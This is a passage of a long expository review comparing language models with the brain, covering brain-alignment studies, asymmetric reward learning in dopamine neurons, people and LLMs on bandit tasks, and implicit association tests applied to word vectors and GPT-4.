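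An untrained network's activity reflects both sentence length and position by accident. The researchers added up the activity for all the tokens in a sentence to get one pattern for the sentence. A function inside each layer turns values centred on zero into values that are positive on average, so the sum grows with the number of tokens. If a unit's average activity is 0.1 per token, the sum is about 0.5 for a sentence of five tokens and 1.5 for a sentence of 15. GPT2-XL also adds a different set of numbers to its input for each position in the text, so sentences at the same position have similar activity. A regression can use both features, but neither is evidence that the network processes language as the brain does.

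For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added more features step by step. This table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the features accounted for in the two passage experiments:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
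| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The researchers replaced pronouns in the text with the words they referred to before deriving the static vectors. Keeping the original pronouns and using GloVe vectors made little difference. For the ECoG recordings, a feature that represented only a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained.

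Every feature in the table is identical for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", although the two sentences describe different events. They contain the same words in the same senses, so their word vectors add up to the same total, and they have the same length and grammatical structure. A model could therefore get most of GPT2-XL's score on these recordings without representing who did what to whom.

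This doesn't mean that GPT2-XL fails to represent it, or that the brain represents it differently. The passages were not designed to test word order, and Feghhi and colleagues caution that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with more recordings from each person. The role of position is also unclear. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that information about token position tends to improve the match between transformers and brain recordings. This could be because a model needs word order to work out the structure of a sentence, or because brain signals rise or fall as a sentence or story goes on.

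### A test that no language model passed

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) argues that prediction scores are not enough and sets four requirements for calling a model aligned with the brain. First, the model's activity must predict new recordings better than simple features and controls do. The controls included random numbers with as many dimensions as the model's activity, and the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the words. Second, the model's pattern of matches across the brain must resemble the pattern found when one brain recording is compared with another. Third, removing a proposed mechanism from the model's activity must make it worse at predicting the corresponding brain signals. Fourth, the score must be reasonably close to the reliability of the recordings.

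Jia applied the requirements to two sets of recordings from electrodes in or on the brain and one set from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. None of the 414 comparisons for the prediction requirement passed, and nothing passed any of the other three requirements. Many of the 414 comparisons would have counted as successes under a looser rule. For example, 196 beat the simple features but not the best control.

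The evidence supported claims about the recordings but not about the models. All 108 estimates of the recordings' reliability were above the minimum, and Jia could detect the timing of words in both sets tested for it. An artificial signal that Jia added to simulated data met all four requirements, so meeting them was possible in principle.

The failures are hard to interpret. In recordings of people listening to a podcast, one person's brain activity failed the second requirement when used as a model of another person's, so a language model's failure on the same recordings is weak evidence that it differs from the brain. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and recorded activity, even before Jia applied any controls. Goldstein and colleagues successfully predicted podcast recordings from every layer of GPT2-XL, so the problem may lie partly in how Jia's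 analysis prepared the data. Jia limits the conclusion to the data and models in the analysis and does not rule out alignment in general.

### How the match develops in training

Comparing finished models makes it hard to separate the effect of learning from other differences between them. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They used 34 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models' similarity to the brain's language network levelled off early, while their abilities kept growing. The similarity followed formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules) more closely than functional competence (which includes world knowledge and reasoning).

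This fits the view that the language network handles language itself and that other parts of the brain do most of the reasoning. It also limits what we can conclude from the 2021 correlation. Models generally keep getting better at predicting the next word during pretraining, so if their match to the brain stops improving, better prediction does not always bring a better match.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) also connects the match with formal competence. It tests OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, at ten checkpoints between 1 billion and about 4 trillion training tokens. As the model acquires formal competence, a difference emerges between how well it predicts activity on the left side of the brain, where people mainly process language, and on the right. Anyone who attributes the match to a control such as sentence length would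 have to explain why this difference appears only as the model learns.

Results on model size are less consistent with an early plateau. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models predicted ECoG recordings of a 30-minute story better than smaller ones, including in a group of models trained on the same text. A larger model's alignment with the brain could keep improving after a smaller model's has stopped. But alignment scores also depend on the recordings and the fitting method, so studies that differ in these may disagree for reasons unrelated to size.

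### Removing the parts that resemble the brain

None of these studies tests whether a language model uses the activity that matches the brain. Researchers can test this by switching off the matching parts of the model and measuring what it can no longer do. The reverse tests on image networks left a similar question open.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this for attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head combines information from earlier tokens in different proportions. The task was to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. People saw seven icons and chose the eighth, while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brain activity with EEG (electrodes on the scalp). After three solved examples, the models got the same patterns written as words or symbols.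 The task tests reasoning about sequences more than language comprehension.

The researchers scored every head in 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. For the brain score, they used representational similarity analysis to compare a head's outputs for eight patterns with the EEG signals from the front of the scalp. The patching score measured a head's influence on the answer. To calculate it, they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its output for an intact prompt, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For most models, they used a faster approximation that gave nearly the same results. A concept score measured whether a head represented the same pattern similarly in English words, German words and symbols.

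Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the 17 models. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score, from the highest down, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads:

| Order of removal | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
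| Patching score | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

In the largest Llama model, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, or 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the heads with the highest brain scores had about the same effect in that model as removing heads at random, but it did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models. The heads that resembled the EEG contributed somewhat to the task, but most of them were not the heads it depended on.

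Two types of head recurred among those with high brain scores. "Repetition heads" gave most weight to repeated items, such as the As in AAABAAA, and "novelty heads" gave most weight to the odd one out. In all 17 models, the items that novelty heads weighted most tended to be the ones people looked at longest. But removing novelty heads reduced accuracy less on average than removing random heads. In the largest Llama model, accuracy was still 63.5% after the researchers removed the 800 heads most similar to the novelty profile, compared with less than 50% after typical random removals.

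The similarity between novelty heads and human gaze is ambiguous, because the odd one out was also the correct answer in five of the eight patterns. People might have looked at it because it was unusual or because they had worked out the answer. Human gaze matched the novelty heads much less closely in the other three patterns.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the low correlation between brain scores and patching scores. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and the researchers averaged the EEG over participants, so the brain scores may be too imprecise to correlate strongly with anything. The EEG signals followed people's eye movements, so they may reflect looking at the icons as much as reasoning about them. Removing a head may do little damage because other heads do the same job. Even so, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the assumption that the parts of a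 model most like the brain matter most for its answers.

Pinier and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected units in language models using the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. Those units resembled the brain more than random units did, and removing them damaged the models more. The two results are compatible because a unit that responds to language in general is not the same as a head whose activity resembles the EEG from a particular task.

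### Training a model away from the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) changed the weights of language models, rather than removing parts of them, so that the models' activity no longer predicted brain activity. They started with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book and six people reading stories from a radio show.

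They attached an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the brain recordings, but reversed the sign of its error signal as it passed back into the rest of the model. In the two-weight chain used earlier to explain backpropagation, this would mean adjusting w2 to reduce the error but w1 to increase it. The output learns to use any information about the brain that reaches it, while the rest of the model learns to remove that information. At the same time, the researchers trained the model to keep predicting the text. Control models went through the same procedure with the brain recordings in a shuffled order, which left no consistent information about the brain to remove.

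Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models in which one had become clearly worse at predicting brain activity but neither was reliably better at predicting the text. They then used probes on more than 200 datasets to test what the models' activity represented about grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. The models trained to predict brain activity less accurately did worse overall, especially on grammar and meaning. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with one set of brain recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other, where the training had reduced the model's match with the brain by less. Training models to predict brain activity more accurately improved their results.

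Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for a language model's linguistic competence, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Brain activity during reading depends on the words, their grammar and their meaning, so a model that removes everything useful for predicting it will lose some information about all three. Training a model to remove information about reading times might have a similar effect, and that would not show that reading times are necessary for competence. The shuffled images rule out damage from the training procedure itself, but the loss of linguistic information could still explain the result.

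The same experiment also weakens the evidence for a link between the brain and next-word prediction. The altered models lost much of their match with the brain without becoming reliably worse at predicting the text. This suggests that a model can predict words about equally well even when its activity is less like the brain's. However, the models were tested on the same kind of text they were trained on, and the test might have missed a small drop in performance.

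### Shared computation, shared abstraction or shared statistics

Schrimpf and Goldstein's groups both explain the match as shared computation. They argue that brains and language models are alike because both continually predict upcoming words and process them in similar ways. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, cite independent evidence that people predict while they listen, from many studies in which unexpected words produce distinctive electrical signals in the brain. But they doubt that prediction explains why language models match the brain. A model that learns to predict text has to discover features that are useful for many purposes, and those features might be enough to produce the match.

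Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested the two explanations by comparing layers within the same model. They used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and ECoG recordings from a podcast. In all six language models they tested, next-token predictions improved from layer to layer, up to the last. But the layer that best predicted brain activity was always between 40% and 70% of the way through the model.

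The middle layers differed from the others in their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which their activity varies. A curled wire occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. Earlier work had found that a language model's intrinsic dimension peaks in the layers where it builds abstract features of grammar and meaning. Across the layers of the six models, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fMRI score and 0.83 with the ECoG score. If prediction explains the match, surprisal should have a strong negative correlation with both scores. Its correlations were −0.63 with the fMRI score and −0.31 with the ECoG score.

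This is good evidence that a layer does not match the brain merely because it is close to producing a prediction. It is weaker evidence that prediction plays no part, because training shaped the middle layers' features to help the last layer predict. Cheng and colleagues allow for this, describing next-word prediction as one task, though perhaps not the only one, that is complex enough to require abstraction. Their speech models offer a way to separate abstraction from next-word prediction. The part of Whisper that processes sound, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech, showed the same relation between intrinsic dimension and fMRI scores, with a correlation of 0.97, but one of the other two speech models did not.

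Cheng and colleagues also report that training models to predict the brain better increased both their intrinsic dimension and the information about meaning in their activity. This shows that improving the match can cause features to become richer, but it doesn't show that adding any rich feature would improve the match.

A third explanation, shared statistics, requires even less similarity between the two systems. Words with related meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, and GloVe's vectors capture this from counts of which words occur together. If the brain responds similarly to words with related meanings, these vectors will predict some of its activity, even though GloVe does not process sentences. Feghhi and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since static vectors, sentence length and position accounted for most of GPT2-XL's score. The explanation fits the order of Goldstein's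 layers and Cheng's middle layers less well, because a static vector is the same at every moment and has no layers.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore the weakest. The match in timing is consistent with a shared mechanism, but Pinier's ablations show that a resemblance to brain activity can be a poor indication of how a model gets its answer. Shared abstraction and shared statistics are harder to tell apart, because ordinary text contains both kinds of information. Pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" separate them. If a model's middle layers predict how brain activity differs between the two sentences, the sum of the word vectors cannot be the reason, because it is the same for both.

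## Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

Brains and language models are so complicated that researchers can rarely write down the steps they take. Learning from rewards is simpler, because a short equation describes much of it in animals, people and some computer programs. If the equation is changed so that good outcomes affect learning more than bad ones, it describes how a learner could come to expect too much. If the changed equation fits the choices of both people and language models, they might acquire this bias in the same way.

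The equation keeps a running estimate, V, of the reward to expect from something, such as a slot machine. After each outcome r, the estimate changes:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is positive if the outcome was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the outcome. Suppose V is 0.5, a is 0.2 and the machine pays 1. The error is 0.5, so V rises to 0.6. If the machine then pays nothing, the error is −0.6 and V falls to 0.48. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another.

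### How unequal learning rates bias an estimate

Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, and the machine pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. When the estimate V is 0.5, a win raises it by 0.15 and a loss lowers it by 0.05, so it drifts upwards. At 0.75 the two effects balance, because a win adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a loss subtracts 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The estimate keeps moving up and down, but it settles around 0.75, and more experience does not bring it closer to the true average of 0.5.

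If the machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and a+ and a− are the rates for good and bad surprises, the estimate settles around

a+p / (a+p + a−(1 − p))

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) shows more generally that when the learning rates are unequal, the learned value converges on an expectile, a kind of average that weights outcomes above and below it differently.

### Dopamine neurons and prediction errors

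The best-known evidence that brains compute prediction errors comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings of these neurons in monkeys. Before training, an unexpected drop of fruit juice made most of the neurons fire a short burst. After the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

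The simple equation cannot explain the burst at the light, since no reward has arrived yet. Schultz and colleagues explained it with temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science that also counts changes in the reward expected later:

error = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and the juice be worth 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These values match the burst, the lack of response and the drop in firing.

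In this theory, all dopamine neurons use the same estimate of the reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested an alternative from artificial intelligence. Engineers had found that some systems learned much better if they kept many estimates, each giving a different relative weight to good and bad surprises. For example, three estimates might give good surprises 25%, 50% and 75% of the total weight. If a machine pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, these estimates settle around 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, whereas they all settle at 0.5 if the machine always pays 0.5. Together, the estimates therefore distinguish a gamble from a certain reward with the same average, which a single unbiased estimate cannot do.

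The researchers analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random. If all the neurons used the same estimate, they should all have switched from reduced to increased firing at about the same amount. Instead, a 5-microlitre reward raised firing reliably above normal in 13 of 40 cells and reduced it in 10 others. Some cells thus used low estimates ("pessimistic") and others used high ones ("optimistic"), even within the same animal. In cells that switched at larger amounts, firing also rose more steeply for good surprises, relative to how steeply it fell for bad ones, as the theory predicts.

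In this case, an idea from artificial networks led to a new prediction about neurons, which is stronger evidence than a match found afterwards. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, where neurons also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

These results do not explain why a whole person would be optimistic. In the mice, good surprises had 48% of the total weight on average, so the cells were close to balanced as a group. Something else would have to cause an overall bias, and it may be the amount of dopamine. In 2004, Michael Frank and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, learned more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good outcomes when on it.

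### The dispute over dopamine

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes experiments in which dopamine neurons also responded to visual cues, movements and threats. The most developed alternative is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a model by Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues. In ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause, whereas in temporal-difference learning the animal uses a cue to predict what will follow.

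When a mouse repeatedly receives sugar without warning, the classic model predicts that dopamine release will decrease as the sugar becomes less surprising, whereas ANCCR predicts that it will increase. Namboodiri's group found an increase, and reported that ANCCR did better in all 11 of the group's experiments. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist who ran the same tests, told The Transmitter that prediction-error models could explain most of the data if researchers adjusted the models' settings. Namboodiri replies that a theory flexible enough to fit any data explains little, and that no single version of the prediction-error theory fits all the known results.

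A later experiment produced evidence against ANCCR. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* reports that mice and their dopamine neurons responded less to a reward cue when the mice also received extra rewards without warning. The responses did not change if a separate cue came before the extra rewards. Temporal-difference learning can explain this result, which ANCCR did not predict. Unannounced rewards raise the mouse's expectation of reward between trials, so the cue raises it less. This explanation depends on how the modeller represents the time between trials, which is the kind of flexibility Namboodiri objects to. But artificial networks trained by temporal-difference learning developed a similar representation without the researchers designing it.

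*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes more recent, unpublished work by Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard. The group used light to activate cells in the striatum that connect to dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons fired a burst and then became less active than usual, even in untrained mice. This circuit therefore roughly subtracts the recent past from the present, as the temporal-difference error formula requires. Namboodiri told Mesa that the result does not completely rule out ANCCR, and Uchida does not claim that all reward learning works this way.

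The prediction-error account therefore remains the leading one, though it may describe only some dopamine neurons. If dopamine turned out to do something else, the equation could still describe people's choices, but fitting it to those choices would reveal less about the brain.

### Good and bad news in people

In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, such as a serious illness. The researchers then told them how common each misfortune was and asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more after good news, when the figure was lower than their estimate, than after bad news, when it was higher.

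Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern could be a statistical artefact. One problem is how the experiments classify news as good or bad. Suppose a woman thinks that 20% of people will be burgled, but puts her own risk at 10% because she lives on the fifth floor. She then learns that the average is 15%. This is good news, and she sensibly reduces her own estimate to 7.5%. But 15% is higher than 10%, so the researchers count it as bad news that she failed to accept. If most people consider themselves safer than average, such cases will make them look optimistic. The critics simulated unbiased people, who showed the same pattern, and found no optimistic updating in five experiments of their own. Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in 2017 with further analyses in which the bias remained.

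Another way to avoid the problem is to give two people the same starting belief and the same evidence, but arrange the payments so that the evidence is good news for only one of them. *Belief updating* reports an experiment of this kind about money, which found no difference in how people learned from good and bad news. If the bias is real, it may be limited to beliefs about oneself.

Bandit tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between options with uncertain rewards, provide separate evidence. Researchers infer learning rates from people's choices instead of asking them what they expect. They assume that people usually choose the option with the higher V, then find the learning rates that make the observed choices most probable. Using this method, Germain Lefebvre, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found in 2017 that people learned more from good surprises than from bad ones.

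Palminteri and others later found that the bias depended on choice. When people also saw what the other option would have paid, they learned more about that option from bad surprises than from good ones. When someone else chose for them, they learned equally from good and bad surprises. This looks more like confirmation bias than general optimism, because good news about the chosen option and bad news about the other one both suggest that the person chose well.

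### The same tasks with language models

In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) gave these tasks to language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 1.2. The prompt contained a description of casinos with two slot machines each, a list of the outcomes so far and a question about which machine to play next. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the list in the prompt.

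In the first task, taken from Lefebvre's experiment, the machines paid 50 cents with a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75. The model made 24 choices in each of four casinos, and the researchers repeated the task 50 times. The average loss from not choosing the better machine fell from 9 cents on the first choice to 5 cents on the last. The equation fitted the choices better with two learning rates than with one. The rates were 0.86 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones, a much larger difference than in people.

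In the second task, the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid. As in people, the fitted learning rates were higher when the chosen machine paid more than expected and when the other machine would have paid less than expected. An equation with two rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that did not, fitted better than an equation with four separate rates.

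The third task tested what happened when the model had no choice. For half of the listed outcomes in some casinos, the prompt said that "someone else played". The model's learning rates for its own choices were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones, but a single rate was enough to describe its learning from the other player's outcomes. The other player also used both machines equally often, whereas the model could choose one more often, so the two conditions differed in more than who was said to have played.

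Schubert and colleagues also gave the first task to seven other models: Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2. All showed the bias. The Llama models were more biased after the stage of training that rewards replies people prefer, but the versions without that training showed the bias too. Pretraining is therefore enough to produce it, at least in this family. The larger Llama models were less biased.

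All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later work has not settled whether newer ones behave the same way. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models chose stubbornly even when neither option was better. It attributes this to slow learning combined with a strong tendency to choose whichever option has the higher estimated value. But its equation uses one learning rate for all surprises, so it could not detect whether the models learned differently from good and bad ones.

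### What the fitted learning rates show

A learner that tends to repeat its choices can look like an optimistic one. Claude's learning rates were 0.86 for wins and 0.08 for losses. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and both machines start with an estimated value of 0.5, one win raises the estimate for the chosen machine to 0.93. It then takes eight losses in a row to bring that estimate below the untried machine's 0.5. The fitted equation therefore describes a player who wins once and keeps playing the same machine through a long losing streak. A player who simply tended to repeat earlier choices would do much the same, without overestimating either machine.

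A language model may repeat its earlier choices because it was pretrained to continue patterns in text. If it has mostly chosen machine B, the prompt contains a long list of lines about machine B. Schubert and colleagues found that features of the text unrelated to reward could affect the choice. Claude tended to choose machines labelled I or U and avoid those labelled X, Y or Z, so they excluded these letters. But the equations they compared differed only in their learning rates, and none had a separate term for repetition. Such a term would show how much of the bias remained after accounting for repetition.

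Repetition could also explain much of the other two results. A player who sticks with a machine after it loses, or after the other machine would have won, will seem to ignore evidence against the choice. Another player's outcomes do not result from the model's own earlier choices, so repetition is less likely to make the rates for those outcomes unequal. The researchers acknowledge that another process might produce the pattern, but add that experiments on people have not yet supported the alternatives.

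Their own explanation is that the bias may be a good solution to the task. They trained small transformers from scratch to win as much as possible on bandit tasks, and fitting the same equations to the transformers' choices gave the same three results. Earlier simulations suggest why unequal rates could help. This table uses the formula for the settling point to show what a learner would expect from the four kinds of machine in the second and third tasks, again with a win as 1 and a loss as 0:

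| True chance of winning | Estimate with rates of 0.3 (good) and 0.1 (bad) | Estimate with rates of 0.1 (good) and 0.3 (bad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

In a casino where two machines pay out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the optimistic learner's estimates are 0.42 apart and the pessimistic learner's only 0.14, so the optimist can more easily tell which machine is better. In a second casino, where the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the pessimist has the advantage. All of these estimates are off by more than 0.05, so both learners are biased if they are judged by accuracy. If they are judged by how much money they win, optimism is a mistake only in the second casino.

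Researchers could test this explanation. A learner that adapts to its task should become less optimistic, or even pessimistic, where wins are common. The second task included both kinds of casino, but the researchers fitted one set of learning rates to each run of the whole task. Fitting separate rates for each kind would show whether the bias changes in the expected direction. If Claude were equally optimistic in both, its bias would more likely be a fixed habit than a good solution to the task.

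The small transformers' unequal learning rates are hard to reconcile with earlier work that Schubert and colleagues cite, which shows that training of this kind produces nearly ideal learners. Ideal learners update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and in this task that means giving good and bad surprises equal weight. If an ideal learner starts with no idea how often a machine wins, its estimate after 7 wins in 10 plays is 8/12, or about 0.67. Another win raises this to 9/13, and a loss lowers it to 8/13. In both cases the estimate moves by one thirteenth of the prediction error. The learning rate falls as the learner gains experience, but it stays the same for good and bad surprises. So either the small transformers were not close to ideal, or the unequal rates reflect how they chose and not how their estimates changed. Fitting an equation with fixed rates might make a learner that has good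 reason to stay with a machine look like one that ignores losses.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker still. The dopamine studies measured activity inside the brain, and the medication in Frank's experiment changed the balance between learning from good and bad outcomes, but the results for language models come only from their choices. Schubert and colleagues suggest finding the units in a language model that represent bad surprises and switching them off. If the equation describes the model's internal steps, this should make the model more optimistic, and swapping the activity of the units for good and bad surprises should make it pessimistic. If the model is merely repeating itself, neither change should have these effects.

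## Social associations in people and in text-trained models

Unequal learning rates can give a learner a bias that is not in its evidence, but an associative bias, such as linking women with the home, may come straight from the evidence, because people often write about the two together. Psychologists have a standard test for such links in people, and computer scientists have adapted it for word vectors and chat assistants.

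### How the Implicit Association Test works

Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. A person taking the test sorts words as quickly as possible by pressing a left or right key. In one round, the left key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key is for insects and unpleasant words, so both "tulip" and "joy" go left. In another round, the words are the same but flowers and insects swap keys, so "joy" shares a key with "wasp". A person who associates flowers with pleasantness finds the first round easier and responds faster.

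The score is the difference between the average response times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of the response times. If someone averages 700 milliseconds with the first pairing and 850 with the second, and the standard deviation is 300, the score is 150/300 = 0.5. Without the division, people whose responses are slow and variable would tend to get larger scores for that reason alone. The score is also relative, so someone who likes insects but likes flowers more can score the same as someone who dislikes insects.

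To measure a social association, researchers might replace the flowers and insects with male and female names, and the pleasant and unpleasant words with words about careers and families. They call the result implicit bias, as opposed to explicit bias, which people report when asked for their opinions. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), people who report egalitarian views often show implicit biases, and measures of implicit and explicit bias correlate only weakly.

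### The same test for word vectors

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the test for GloVe, the static word vectors that did poorly at predicting brain activity. They used ready-made vectors with 300 numbers for each word, based on which words occur within ten words of each other in 840 billion tokens of web text.

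Their substitute for response time was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each flower or insect word w, they calculated:

association of w = mean cosine with the pleasant words − mean cosine with the unpleasant words

In an invented example, four words have vectors of two numbers each: "lovely" is (1, 0), "nasty" is (0, 1), "rose" is (0.8, 0.6) and "wasp" is (0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. "Rose" has a cosine of 0.8 with "lovely" and 0.6 with "nasty", so its association is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The association of "wasp" is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

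The effect size is the flowers' average association minus the insects' average association, divided by the standard deviation across all these words. In the example, it is 0.4/0.2 = 2. This is the highest possible value, and a test with one flower and one insect always gives it if the flower has the higher association, however small the difference. With more words, the effect size depends on how much the two sets overlap. If two flowers have associations of 0.3 and 0.1 and two insects have 0.1 and −0.1, the averages differ by 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the effect size is about 1.4.

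Caliskan and her coauthors tried eight IATs for which they could find suitable word lists, and GloVe showed the human association in all of them:

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers (vs insects) with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments (vs weapons) with pleasant words | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American (vs African American) names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
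| Male (vs female) names with career rather than family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics (vs arts) with male words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science (vs arts) with male words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental (vs physical) disease with temporary rather than permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young (vs old) people's names with pleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The researchers warn that the two columns are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in the GloVe tests are words instead of people. The effects match only in direction, not in relative size. The gender and career effect is the smallest in people and the largest in GloVe, and the correlation between the columns is about −0.14.

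### What the statistics of text can explain

GloVe learned its associations with words such as "flower" and "nurse" only from text, so the statistics of text are enough to produce such associations in a model. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing a bias to its sources in the training text, which would be impossible to do with a person's lifetime of experience.

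Some of the associations reflect facts about society. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of an occupation's association with women in GloVe and the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. For names that both men and women have, a name's association with women correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census. Associations of this kind can accurately reflect who does which job, but no comparable fact could make one group's names unpleasant.

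These comparisons each cover one year, so they do not show that text changes as society does. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) cites research that used word vectors to study biases across a century. It also criticises the usual methods, because the word lists are often short and many studies have no neutral control words. Without these, an apparent change in a stereotype could be part of a wider change in how people use words.

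The match with the IAT is weaker evidence about how people acquire their associations. People can also learn associations from experience, such as seeing who works in hospitals and on building sites or being stung by wasps. They may also write warmly about flowers because they already like them, so the text may partly result from the association. GloVe also had far more text than anyone could hear or read. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 150 million words, and GloVe's vectors were trained on more than 5,000 times that number.

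Caliskan and colleagues suggest that researchers treat language as the default explanation for how prejudice passes between generations, and check whether learning the language would be enough before proposing another explanation. This is a sensible way to choose what to test first, but it doesn't show that language is the correct explanation.

Better evidence that people learn associations from language comes from words such as "cause", which often appears near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore", which often appears near words like "peace" and "health". As Apsel and Jones explain, David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that people rate such words as neutral but respond to them on implicit tests as if they were negative or positive. It is hard to see how people could have learned these associations except from the surrounding words, whereas associations with social groups have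 many other possible sources.

The match also provides almost no evidence about how people store associations. GloVe is a fixed table of numbers and has no response times, so the comparison depends on a linking hypothesis that high cosine similarity corresponds to fast responses. The two tests also correspond only loosely in what they measure. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the word-vector test measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. People write down opinions they hold openly, and these affect the vectors as much as any association the writers would deny.

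### Chat assistants that pass explicit tests

Chat assistants, unlike GloVe, have been trained in what to say about social groups. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard tests of explicit bias. When a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. It also wrote about different social groups with similar sentiment, and its answers to 70 yes-or-no decision questions hardly depended on the group.

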